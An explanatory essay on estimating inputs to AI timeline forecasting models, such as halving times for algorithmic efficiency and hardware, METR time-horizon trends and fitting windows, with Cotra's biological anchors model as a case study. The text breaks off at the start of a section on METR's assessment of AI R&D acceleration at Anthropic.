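# Combining fitted trends with expert judgment in the inputs of AI forecasting models

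## What a fitted trend provides and where judgment enters

Quantitative forecasts of AI progress start from a handful of numbers, such as how fast companies add computing power, or how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. A forecasting model combines these inputs and returns a date or a probability. One common target is the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestone comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give their forecasts for it in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The inputs are uncertain, so each one enters the model as a probability distribution. A trend fitted to past data supplies part of that distribution, and the forecaster's judgment supplies the rest.

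Effective compute is training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer doubles the operations while algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute quadruples. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, get 11.25, and round down to 10. They warn that the uncertainties in these factors also compound.

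An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the AI's probability of success against human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because the horizon measures task difficulty rather than the AI's speed, an AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

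### From a straight line to a halving time

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year traces an ever steeper curve, but its logarithm traces a straight line. So the analyst takes the natural logarithm of each observation, plots it against the date, and looks for the line

ln Q = a + b·t

that leaves the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The slope b is the growth rate, in log units per year. Doubling a quantity adds ln 2, or 0.693, to its logarithm, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by b. For a shrinking quantity b is negative, and the same division with the sign dropped gives the halving time. A slope of −0.99 per year means a halving time of 0.70 years, or 8.4 months.

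The points never sit exactly on the line, and another sample would have produced a slightly different slope. The standard error measures how much the slope would typically vary between samples. It equals the typical scatter around the line divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)², the summed squared distances of the observation dates from their average. More observations shrink it, and a longer span of dates shrinks it faster. That is why METR (2026), in a January note on the limitations of time horizons, can treat it as unimportant whether GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Later horizons run to hours, so either value gives nearly the same slope.

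A forecast can be much less certain than the slope it is based on. Suppose an invented series of eleven yearly observations has a fitted slope of 1.00 per year and a scatter of 0.5 around the line, both in natural-log units. The standard error of the slope is 0.5/√110, or about 0.05, which is 5% of the slope. A new observation five years after the last one lies ten years from the middle of the data, so the slope error alone adds an uncertainty of 0.48 to its prediction. The height of the line adds 0.15, and the scatter of the new observation adds 0.5. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.71. The 95% range for the new value is therefore about a factor of four either way, or nearer five after allowing for how roughly eleven points determine the scatter. This range assumes that the line continues.

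### The running example

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance has fallen. Its data cover about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, and include each model's size, amount of training data and score at predicting text from standard collections.

A straight line works badly here. The team tried one in an appendix, taking three well-known models as reference points and tracking how much compute later models used to match them. The halving time was 14.9, 5.9 or 6.9 months, depending on the reference model. For the main result, they instead fitted an equation for prediction error in which better algorithms make a model behave as if it were larger and had trained on more data, with each effect growing by a constant percentage each year. The sum of the two growth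 rates is the growth rate of effective compute from algorithms alone. They kept at most three models from any one paper because models from the same paper share innovations, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute requirement falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still uses this estimate as an input, as one of four that together set its model's rate of efficiency progress.

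To use the estimate in a model, a forecaster needs its spread on the log scale. The 95% interval of a normal distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so

(ln 14.3 − ln 4.5) / 3.92 = 1.156 / 3.92 ≈ 0.295.

One standard deviation either way covers roughly 6.3 to 11.3 months. The published interval implies a spread of 0.32 on the fast side and 0.27 on the slow side, so 0.295 is an average of the two. A log-normal distribution with a median of 8.4 months and a spread of 0.295 has a 95% interval of 4.7 to 15.0 months, which is close enough to the published one for most purposes.

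The interval widens greatly as it compounds. Over five years, a halving time of 14.3 months cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 18, a halving time of 8.4 months by a factor of about 140, and a halving time of 4.5 months by a factor of more than 10,000.

### Drawing inputs in a Monte Carlo model

A Monte Carlo model handles this uncertainty by drawing a random value for each input, computing the outcome, and repeating the process many times. Tadepalli models whether AI progress could keep accelerating on its own with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. The model uses "effective compute" in a different sense, to mean the research work that those chips can supply. Two of its six inputs are log-normal, two are uniform, and two are log-uniform, meaning that intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely. The conditions for self-sustaining acceleration held in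 49% of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli notes that this is a share of draws, not the probability of the event, because it depends on input distributions chosen to span the published evidence.

To make one draw in the running example, the computer picks a number z from a standard normal distribution and sets the halving time to 8.4 × e^(0.295z) months. If z is 0.5, the halving time is 9.7 months, and if z is −1.2, it is 5.9 months.

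That recipe makes the halving time log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Tadepalli uses the log-normal for both of the model's fitted growth rates without arguing for it, but there are decent reasons to do so. Errors in growth rates tend to be proportional, so an estimate should be about as likely to be too high by a factor of 1.5 as too low by the same factor. The spread is also the same whether the trend is stated as a halving time or a growth rate, since one is a constant divided by the other. Products of independent log-normal quantities are log-normal too, which suits a quantity like effective compute. A log-normal also keeps the values positive, whereas other fitted intervals can include negative ones. When Ho and colleagues refitted their equation to models that do not use the transformer, the now dominant architecture, the central halving time was 8.8 months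 and the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8. A simulation cannot draw sensibly from that interval, because a negative halving time means that requirements are rising, and the halving time goes to infinity as the slope approaches zero.

A lognormal distribution keeps the halving time positive, but it can assign very little probability to slow progress. With a median of 8.4 months and a spread of 0.295 in natural-log units, the probability of a halving time above two years is about one in 5,000. Anyone who thinks researchers might run low on good ideas will find that absurdly low, and the calculation provides no way to correct it.

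### What the fit leaves out

A standard error measures only how much the slope would vary across samples if the equation were right. Ho and colleagues also considered uncertainty about the equation itself by comparing around 90 versions and merging the halving times from the ten that predicted best. The median barely changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. By the same calculation as before, the log standard deviation rises from 0.295 to 0.63, with most of the extra width on the fast side. Including uncertainty about the form of the equation therefore more than doubled the spread, even though the comparison covered only equations that one team thought worth trying.

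Time horizons have a version of the same problem. Fitting a straight line to their logarithms treats every tenfold increase as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time, and found difficulty nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The choice of curve matters more when the trend is extrapolated. METR's January note points to one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how much horizon growth speeds up over time. Changing it can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it.

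The process behind the data can also change. Ho and colleagues tested for a one-time break in the rate of progress. They found a pronounced difference between the periods before and after the start of 2017 but only marginal differences for other years, and they concede that their test has little statistical power. A shift is easier to see in time horizons. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 release (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. A more drastic change may be under way. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A trend fitted to years when humans did nearly all the research cannot capture that effect.

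Biased measurement is harder to catch than noisy measurement, because noise widens the interval while bias shifts it without any visible sign. The definition of the target alone can shift an estimate. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image classification halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%. For time horizons, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its new suite, and used estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic timing error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still change if the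 people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, and the data to test this are not public. METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Data from the early part of an S-shaped curve cannot locate the ceiling ahead, since that part looks exponential. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve, because small differences in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. This is a sound reason for leaving the ceiling out of the fit, but it is not evidence that the ceiling is far away.

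### Where judgment enters

The forecaster can address these gaps in six ways. The fitting window is the span of years whose data count, and for time horizons the estimated doubling time is 196 days or 131 depending on the window chosen. A Bayesian prior adds what the forecaster believed about the growth rate before seeing the data, so that a short or noisy series moves the estimate less. Widening the spread, say from 0.295 to 0.5, allows for errors that the standard error omits. Scenario weights assign explicit probabilities to a slowdown or an acceleration, and they can make a slowdown more likely than the log-normal does, which gives it almost no probability. Upper limits stop the extrapolation where chips, electricity or money would run out. Pooling rules determine how to combine a model's distribution with an expert's when the two differ.

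The case for adjusting a fitted trend is that leaving it unadjusted is also a judgment. Copying 4.5 to 14.3 months into a model of the 2030s assumes that the process of 2012 to 2023 will continue unchanged, and Ho and colleagues do not offer their interval for that purpose. They write that future progress could be slower if past progress used up the easy gains, or faster with more investment. Forecasters also know things about their data that a regression does not use. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) discusses surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI speeds up their coding. Taken at face value, the answers implied that the gain was doubling about every two months. Correcting for one of the company's models, Mythos Preview, being above the long-term trend lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly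 in deference to two colleagues who felt the true figure was longer.

That example also supports relying on the fitted trend. Anyone can rerun a regression, but not a colleague's judgment. The plain exponential has also described past data fairly well, since METR found that it fitted horizons up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. Expert adjustments, meanwhile, vary widely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose judgment deserves trust. The August update's three forecasters share a model and most of their evidence, yet their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January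 2030.

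## Chosen halving times for hardware and algorithms in compute-based timeline models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that estimated when transformative AI would arrive, based on when a developer could afford the computation to train it. The report shaped AI forecasting for several years. Its central estimate of about 2050 now looks far too late, so it matters mostly as history. It is still unusually useful because Cotra had trend data for two of the inputs, deliberately departed from the trends, and explained why. Enough data now exist to check both choices.

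### How the biological anchors model worked

Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, so that it doubles in two and a half years instead of 25. Writers such as Ray Kurzweil had earlier tried to date human-level AI by asking when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. In an interview with Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said that such forecasts underestimate the cost of finding the right program for that computer to run. Her model includes that cost, which in current AI means the cost of training. Training becomes affordable in the first year in which

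spending × operations per dollar ≥ operations required with 2020 algorithms ÷ algorithmic gain since 2020.

The left side is the computation a developer can buy. The right side is the computation that training takes by then.

Cotra put most of her work into estimating the operations required with 2020 algorithms. Her probability distribution for this input spans about 22 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) and combines six guesses, called biological anchors. *Grokking Bioanchors*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, describes each one. The lowest starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32, and after adjustments has a median of about 10²⁸ operations. The highest counts the computation in all nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. Three more assume a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain, and differ in how long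 the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance, from a second to about 30 years. The last assumes a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Cotra put 65% of the weight on the three brain-sized networks, 10% each on the genome and evolution, and 5% on the single lifetime. She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

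The other inputs were growth rates, which can be added together when stated as doublings per year. In Cotra's long-run values for the most heavily weighted anchor, spending doubles every 2.5 years (0.4 doublings a year), hardware prices halve every 2.5 years (another 0.4), and better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two years (0.5). At those rates, effective compute would double 1.3 times a year.

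The model gave a probability of about 8% that training would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, Cotra warned that the numbers were still changing and that many inputs were not well established.

### The halving time for algorithms

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-classification networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across the six networks, the computation needed halved about every 16 months. They also reported that the time to solve a standard set of optimization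 problems on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months for 21 years.

The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Cotra chose not to examine it closely because most of it predates deep learning and its results are hard to convert into the amount of computation needed for a fixed task. She relied on the interpretation of AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took the study to imply halving times of 13 to 36 months.

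From this material, Cotra chose halving times of 2 to 3.5 years. She used two years for the evolution anchor and the neural networks with the longest feedback delays, three for the genome anchor and the network with short feedback delays, and 3.5 for the lifetime anchor. These are 1.5 to 2.6 times the fitted halving time of 16 months.

Cotra gave three reasons for assuming slower algorithmic progress than in image classification, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes at length. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, so large groups of researchers can work directly on making it more efficient. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could directly reduce the compute needed to train one, and any efficiency gains would have to carry over from work on other tasks. Such a model might also need progress in several partly separate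 areas, such as vision, language and motor control, before the total compute needed to train it halved. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment, and that some readers would want to adjust the other way.

Cotra varied the values between anchors, reasoning that if an anchor implies training already takes fairly little compute, today's methods must be close to the best possible and have less room to improve. This particularly lowers the odds of early dates, which come from the anchors with low compute requirements.

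She also capped the total gain available by 2100 at a factor of 100 for the lifetime anchor and the short-feedback network, 1,000 for the genome anchor and the medium-feedback network, 10,000 for the long-feedback network, and 100,000 for the evolution anchor. She told Filan that she had made these up with "basically nothing to go on", and that she knew less about algorithms than about the other two growth inputs.

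### The halving time for hardware

There was much more data for hardware, but the estimated rate of progress depended on the period. According to a compilation on the wiki of AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, computing performance per dollar has risen tenfold about every five years since 1940, a doubling time of 1.5 years. Between 2008 and 2018 growth was slower, with a doubling time nearer 3.5 years.

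Cotra thought the recent decade was probably the better guide to the near future, and that it reflected diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the faster trend had lasted far longer and had continued through more than one change of technology, and she saw no sense in projecting one slow decade over a period several times as long. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was so much better than its predecessor that a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years looked more plausible. Chips designed for deep learning could bring a one-time gain of about sixfold, with roughly a factor of three coming from more efficient movement of data within the chip and a factor of two from less precise arithmetic.

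She settled on 2.5 years. She therefore assumed that hardware would improve faster than its recent trend and algorithms slower than theirs, so general caution cannot explain both adjustments.

Cotra's hardware cap was also a guess, but she had past progress as a reference. Price-performance had improved by about twelve orders of magnitude in 75 years, and she assumed it would improve by another six over the next 80. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, hardware gains in her model run out after about 50 years and algorithmic gains after about 45.

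The starting level turned out to matter as much as the rate. In 2022 Cotra raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, because the A100 was two to three times better value than her reference chip, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and developers were getting more of each chip's theoretical speed. At a halving time of 2.5 years, that correction equals about eight years of progress.

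### The XPT forecasts of the same inputs

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted their answers into inputs for Cotra's model. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

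For algorithms, the median forecasts implied a halving time of 1.6 years, shorter than any of Cotra's values. But the tournament questions covered image classification up to 2030, while Cotra was modeling transformative AI up to 2100. Hadshar estimated that Cotra had lengthened her fitted halving times by a factor of about 1.7 to allow for that difference. Multiplying 1.6 years by the same factor gives 2.7 years, the middle of Cotra's range.

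The superforecasters expected hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years, with a 90% range of 2.6 to 7.5, compared with Cotra's 2.5. Some of the gap came from the question, which asked for the retail price of general-purpose chips and so excluded savings specific to machine learning. The superforecasters also put less weight on new technologies, such as optical computing, over the longer run. Errors explained some of the gap too. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and in several cases an outdated Wikipedia article had led people to predict future prices higher than those already available.

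Putting the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model moves its median from about 2050 to about 2090. The largest cause was spending, which they expected to double every 8.4 years rather than every 2.5. Combined growth from hardware and spending falls from 0.8 to 0.36 doublings per year, and faster algorithmic progress adds back only about 0.1. The superforecasters also started from much lower spending, at $35 million for the largest training run of 2024, compared with Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. They would not have endorsed the model's output as their own forecast, since it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their inputs and they gave 3.75% when asked directly.

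### What happened to the two rates

Cotra's choice for hardware has held up well. By 2023 Epoch AI estimated that the best chips delivered about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. The superforecasters had predicted 0.7 × 10¹⁸ for 2024, with an upper limit of 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Cotra's 2022 figure for 2025 was also too low, but only slightly. Epoch AI estimated that the price-performance of leading chips grew tenfold per decade, which means it doubled every three years. The hardware factor of 1.5 a year that Genewein and colleagues used in 2026 implies a doubling time of 1.7 years. Cotra's 2.5 years lies between the two.

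In 2026, Astral Codex Ten compared the early forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates, as compiled by John Crox. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, far below the later estimate of 3.0, which is a halving time of 7.6 months. She and Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model built on hers, had expected effective compute, which combines physical computation and algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 in that threefold annual shortfall. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from physical computation, partly because neither model accounted for the possibility that companies would run their training for longer.

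Other estimates also put the rate well above Cotra's. Ho and colleagues found a halving time of 8.4 months for language models, close to Epoch AI's figure, and another version of their paper gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Even 22 months is shorter than the shortest halving time Cotra used. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* combines several estimates by judgment into a gain of about fourfold per year, a halving time of six months. It raises this to perhaps 6.3-fold, a halving time of about 4.5 months, to allow for innovations that help more at larger scales, but calls the size of the adjustment highly uncertain. Forecasters therefore still have to choose a current value from a range of roughly 4.5 to 8.5 months.

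Astral Codex Ten attributes the slow progress in the 2020 fit to the choice of target. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the savings available at that level. Progress is faster on tasks at the limit of what current systems can do. Erdil and Besiroglu's much shorter halving times at higher accuracy are consistent with that explanation.

### Ten years of effective compute

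The gain over ten years is 2 raised to the power of ten divided by the halving time in years.

| Input and source | Halving time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, Hernandez and Brown's fit | 16 months | 181 times |
| Algorithms, Cotra's fastest value | 2 years | 32 times |
| Algorithms, Cotra's slowest value | 3.5 years | 7 times |
| Algorithms, XPT superforecasters | 1.6 years | 76 times |
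| Algorithms, later Epoch AI estimate | 7.6 months | 59,000 times |
| Hardware, 2008 to 2018 | about 3.5 years | 7 times |
| Hardware, Cotra | 2.5 years | 16 times |
| Hardware, XPT superforecasters | 4.1 years | 5 times |
| Hardware, Genewein and colleagues | 1.7 years | 58 times |

If spending and hardware each double every 2.5 years and better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two years, effective compute grows about 8,000-fold in ten years. With the fitted halving time of 16 months for algorithms, it grows about 46,000-fold.

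The choice of halving time affects the forecast date. The medium-feedback network, for example, has a median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ operations. In Cotra's original inputs, a developer in 2025 spends $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The requirement is 75 million times larger, or 26.2 doublings away. At 1.3 doublings a year, the gap closes in 20 years, in 2045. With the fitted halving time, the rate is 1.55 doublings a year and the gap closes in 2042. If algorithms improved threefold each year, it would close in 2036.

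Those dates leave out Cotra's cap on algorithmic progress, which for this anchor is a total gain of 1,000-fold, or ten doublings. Hardware and spending must supply the other 16 doublings, which takes 20 years at 0.8 doublings a year, however quickly the algorithms reach their limit. If algorithmic progress stops at the cap, the date is therefore 2045 at all three rates. The rate matters more when training requires less computation. If it took a thousand times less, the three dates would be 2037, 2035 and 2033 with the cap in place.

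Cotra told Filan that her results were more sensitive to the rates than to the caps, because she cared most about the years before the median and expected the caps to take effect only after 2060. She was largely right about those early years, but the example suggests that near the median the cap on algorithms affected the results more than she thought. This is probably one reason Hadshar could lengthen the XPT halving time by 70% without changing the output much. It also complicates Astral Codex Ten's conclusion that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, because in Cotra's model someone would have to raise the cap as well. Algorithms that improve threefold per year gain a factor of 1,000 in a little over six years, and Cotra had meant that factor to last until 2100.

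### Caution or thin data

Cotra gave three reasons for going slower, but none of them explains why she chose a factor of 1.5 rather than 1.1 or 3. Hadshar left the adjustment out of the main XPT comparison because Cotra had not been explicit about her method. Cotra also said that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* disagrees with her growth rates and calls the disagreement unsurprising, given how she divided her time.

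In log units per year, the later estimate of algorithmic progress is 1.10, the 2020 fit is 0.52, and Cotra's values run from 0.20 to 0.35. Her adjustment to the fit accounts for between 23% and 36% of the shortfall, and the fit's own underestimate accounts for the rest. A forecaster who had copied the fit's 16-month halving time unchanged would still have underestimated ten years of algorithmic progress by a factor of more than 300.

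The stronger part of her defence is that the fit used six points from one task at one level of accuracy. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten adds that she had little freedom because it was the only study of its kind at the time. This slightly overstates how limited she was, since she also had the optimization series and Grace's six domains. But the fastest halving time in any of these sources was 13 months, so no reading of the 2020 evidence would have produced 7.6 months.

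Thin data, however, justify a wide distribution rather than a slower central value. Cotra corrected for the narrowness of the benchmarks, which might have biased the fit, but not for the ease of the target, which might have biased it in the opposite direction. She then entered a single halving time for each anchor, with no spread. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, criticized this, saying that fixed values for hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency made the model overconfident.

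If Cotra had put a spread around her two-year halving time, using a log-normal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.5, a halving time of 7.6 months or less would have had a probability of about 1%, compared with about 7% if the same distribution were centred on the fitted 16 months. Both probabilities are low, but 7% is enough for a faster outcome to show up in the forecast.

Her hardware estimate shows that judgment can also improve on a recent trend. For that estimate, she had decades of data on several technologies, and she put numbers on most of her reasons, such as a factor of three for moving data and a factor of two for arithmetic. Her reasons for projecting slower algorithmic progress were plausible, but she didn't quantify them, so no one could check whether they justified the adjustment.

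### How later models set the same inputs

Davidson's takeoff model, published in 2023, kept Cotra's method of estimating how much computation training requires and added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do part of the work of AI research speeds up further progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) briefly describes the mechanism. Davidson divided research on software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. The share of automated tasks, along with the computation available for experiments and for running the AIs, determines how much research gets done. An equation from growth economics then converts research into software efficiency, with each further gain requiring more effort than the last. The resulting effective compute determines how many tasks AI can automate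 next.

The halving time for algorithms therefore shortens as research effort grows and lengthens as ideas get harder to find, rather than staying at a constant the forecaster chose. The forecaster still chooses the starting pace of progress and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson's starting pace was about as slow as Cotra's.

When others replaced the model's inputs with newer data, its forecast moved roughly a decade earlier without any change to the equations. According to the AI Futures Project, the model originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a person can, in 2040. Updated inputs give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten gives the original median as 2043 and reports that Crox's update yields 2030.

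Epoch AI's GATE follows the same design, with a training requirement based on the brain and automation that feeds back into research. It predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters.

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, replaces the brain comparison with an extrapolation of METR's time horizons and a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need. Together these set the effective compute required for such a system. From there the model resembles Davidson's, with research effort driving software efficiency and automation adding to research effort. It also lets growth in computing power and staff slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy, money and recruitment. Progress in training data has no separate input because the model assumes it keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

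In this model too, the choice of equations can move the date by years. The AI Futures Project's previous model, with median parameters, put a closely related coding milestone in 2027 or 2028, and the new one put it in 2032. The group attributes most of the difference to better modeling of how automation speeds up research, and less to new evidence. Only some parameter values are based on data. The group calls the others intuitive guesses, and its forecasters adjust the model's output by hand before stating their own dates.

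## Choosing which years of data to fit

Changing the fitting window often shifts a forecast by more than the statistical error reported with the fit. For example, METR fitted a line to time horizons over three different spans of years in its Time Horizon 1.1 release. The table shows the growth that each fit implies over three years. Its last column applies that growth to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the longest in the release.

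| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth over three years | 320 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 48 times | 250 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 330 times | 1,770 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 5,300 times | 28,000 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, these horizons are about six weeks, a little under a year, and 14 years.

The reported errors are much smaller than these gaps. METR gives the doubling time in the 2023 fit a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which implies growth by a factor of 110 to 1,200 over three years. It gives no interval for the 2019 fit, which combines new measurements with older ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A fit to the same period using the earlier set of tasks gave almost the same doubling time, with an interval of 162 to 223 days, or growth by a factor of 30 to 108. The two intervals are one day short of overlapping. The logarithm of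 the doubling time has a standard deviation of 0.104 in the 2023 fit, and starting in 2019 instead changes the estimate by 0.41, about four times as much.

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on random resamples of the tasks and the AI's attempts at them. The intervals show how much the doubling time might change with different tasks, but they leave out any uncertainty about which years are relevant.

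The choice of window used to matter less. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), left out its shortest tasks and found that the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025. By January 2026, growth since 2023 was 18% faster than the long-run rate on the original tasks and 50% faster on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent difference in growth between periods comes from the change in tasks.

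### Arguments for long and short windows

A long window gives a more precise slope. With evenly spaced observations, halving the window also halves the number of points, and the slope's standard error rises by a factor of 2.8. A long window also reduces the risk of fitting a period when growth was unusually fast by chance. Analysts usually choose a start date after looking at the chart, and the date where the curve seems to bend upward is partly due to chance. The standard error is calculated as if the start date had been fixed in advance, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing it this way.

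The 2024 acceleration was at first open to the suspicion that its start date had been chosen to fit the data. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January release, points out that METR's original report had only six data points to support its suggestion that horizons might now be doubling every three to five months. Later models stayed on the faster trend, which is much better evidence than the original six points because nobody could have chosen the start date to fit models that did not yet exist.

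The argument for a short window is that developers now build AI differently. GPT-2 learned by predicting text, whereas recent models also go through large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems correctly. If progress under the new method has a different rate, adding older data makes the estimate more precise but less accurate. Epoch AI tested for such a change by comparing a single straight line with a line that bends once and with several smoothly accelerating curves. It judged whether a bend was justified using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra parameter. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

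A recent growth rate can be real but temporary. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came largely from scaling up reinforcement learning. Developers could multiply the computation they used for it while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part. The post therefore forecast that doubling times would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

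The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's latest results show horizons doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. However, the forecast of a slowdown extends to 2027, and AI assistance with research could have offset a slowdown from reinforcement learning.

Even a temporary acceleration leaves later horizons longer than they would otherwise have been. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months produce horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months. A forecaster who expects the old growth rate to return should therefore apply it to the latest measured horizon. Extending the line fitted to data since 2019 would leave out part of the gain already made.

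### The AI Futures Project's revision

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from a median of 5.5 months to 4 months (Daniel Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Eli Lifland). Over three years, a doubling time of 5.5 months gives 93-fold growth, 4.5 months gives 256-fold, and 4 months gives 512-fold.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give three reasons for changing their values: METR's new release showed a faster trend than the old one, newly evaluated models continued the fast growth seen since 2024, and the forecasters had analyzed the existing data further. Their old and new values are close to the doubling times METR fitted to data since 2023, which were 5.4 months on the old tasks and 4.3 months on the new ones. Neither forecaster chose a doubling time as short as the 2.9 months METR found for the period since 2024.

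Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The doubling time was only one cause, since Kokotajlo also cut the horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one.

A short window suits the AI Futures Project's model better than it suits a plain extrapolation. The model takes the present doubling time as an input and accounts for later slowdowns and accelerations separately. A plain extrapolation uses one growth rate for the whole forecast, so that rate has to reflect average conditions over the period. The same forecaster could reasonably use a doubling time of four months in the model and six months in a plain extrapolation.

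### METR's measurement of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) includes a measurement that depends on two time windows, one for recent progress and one for the baseline. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and they used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

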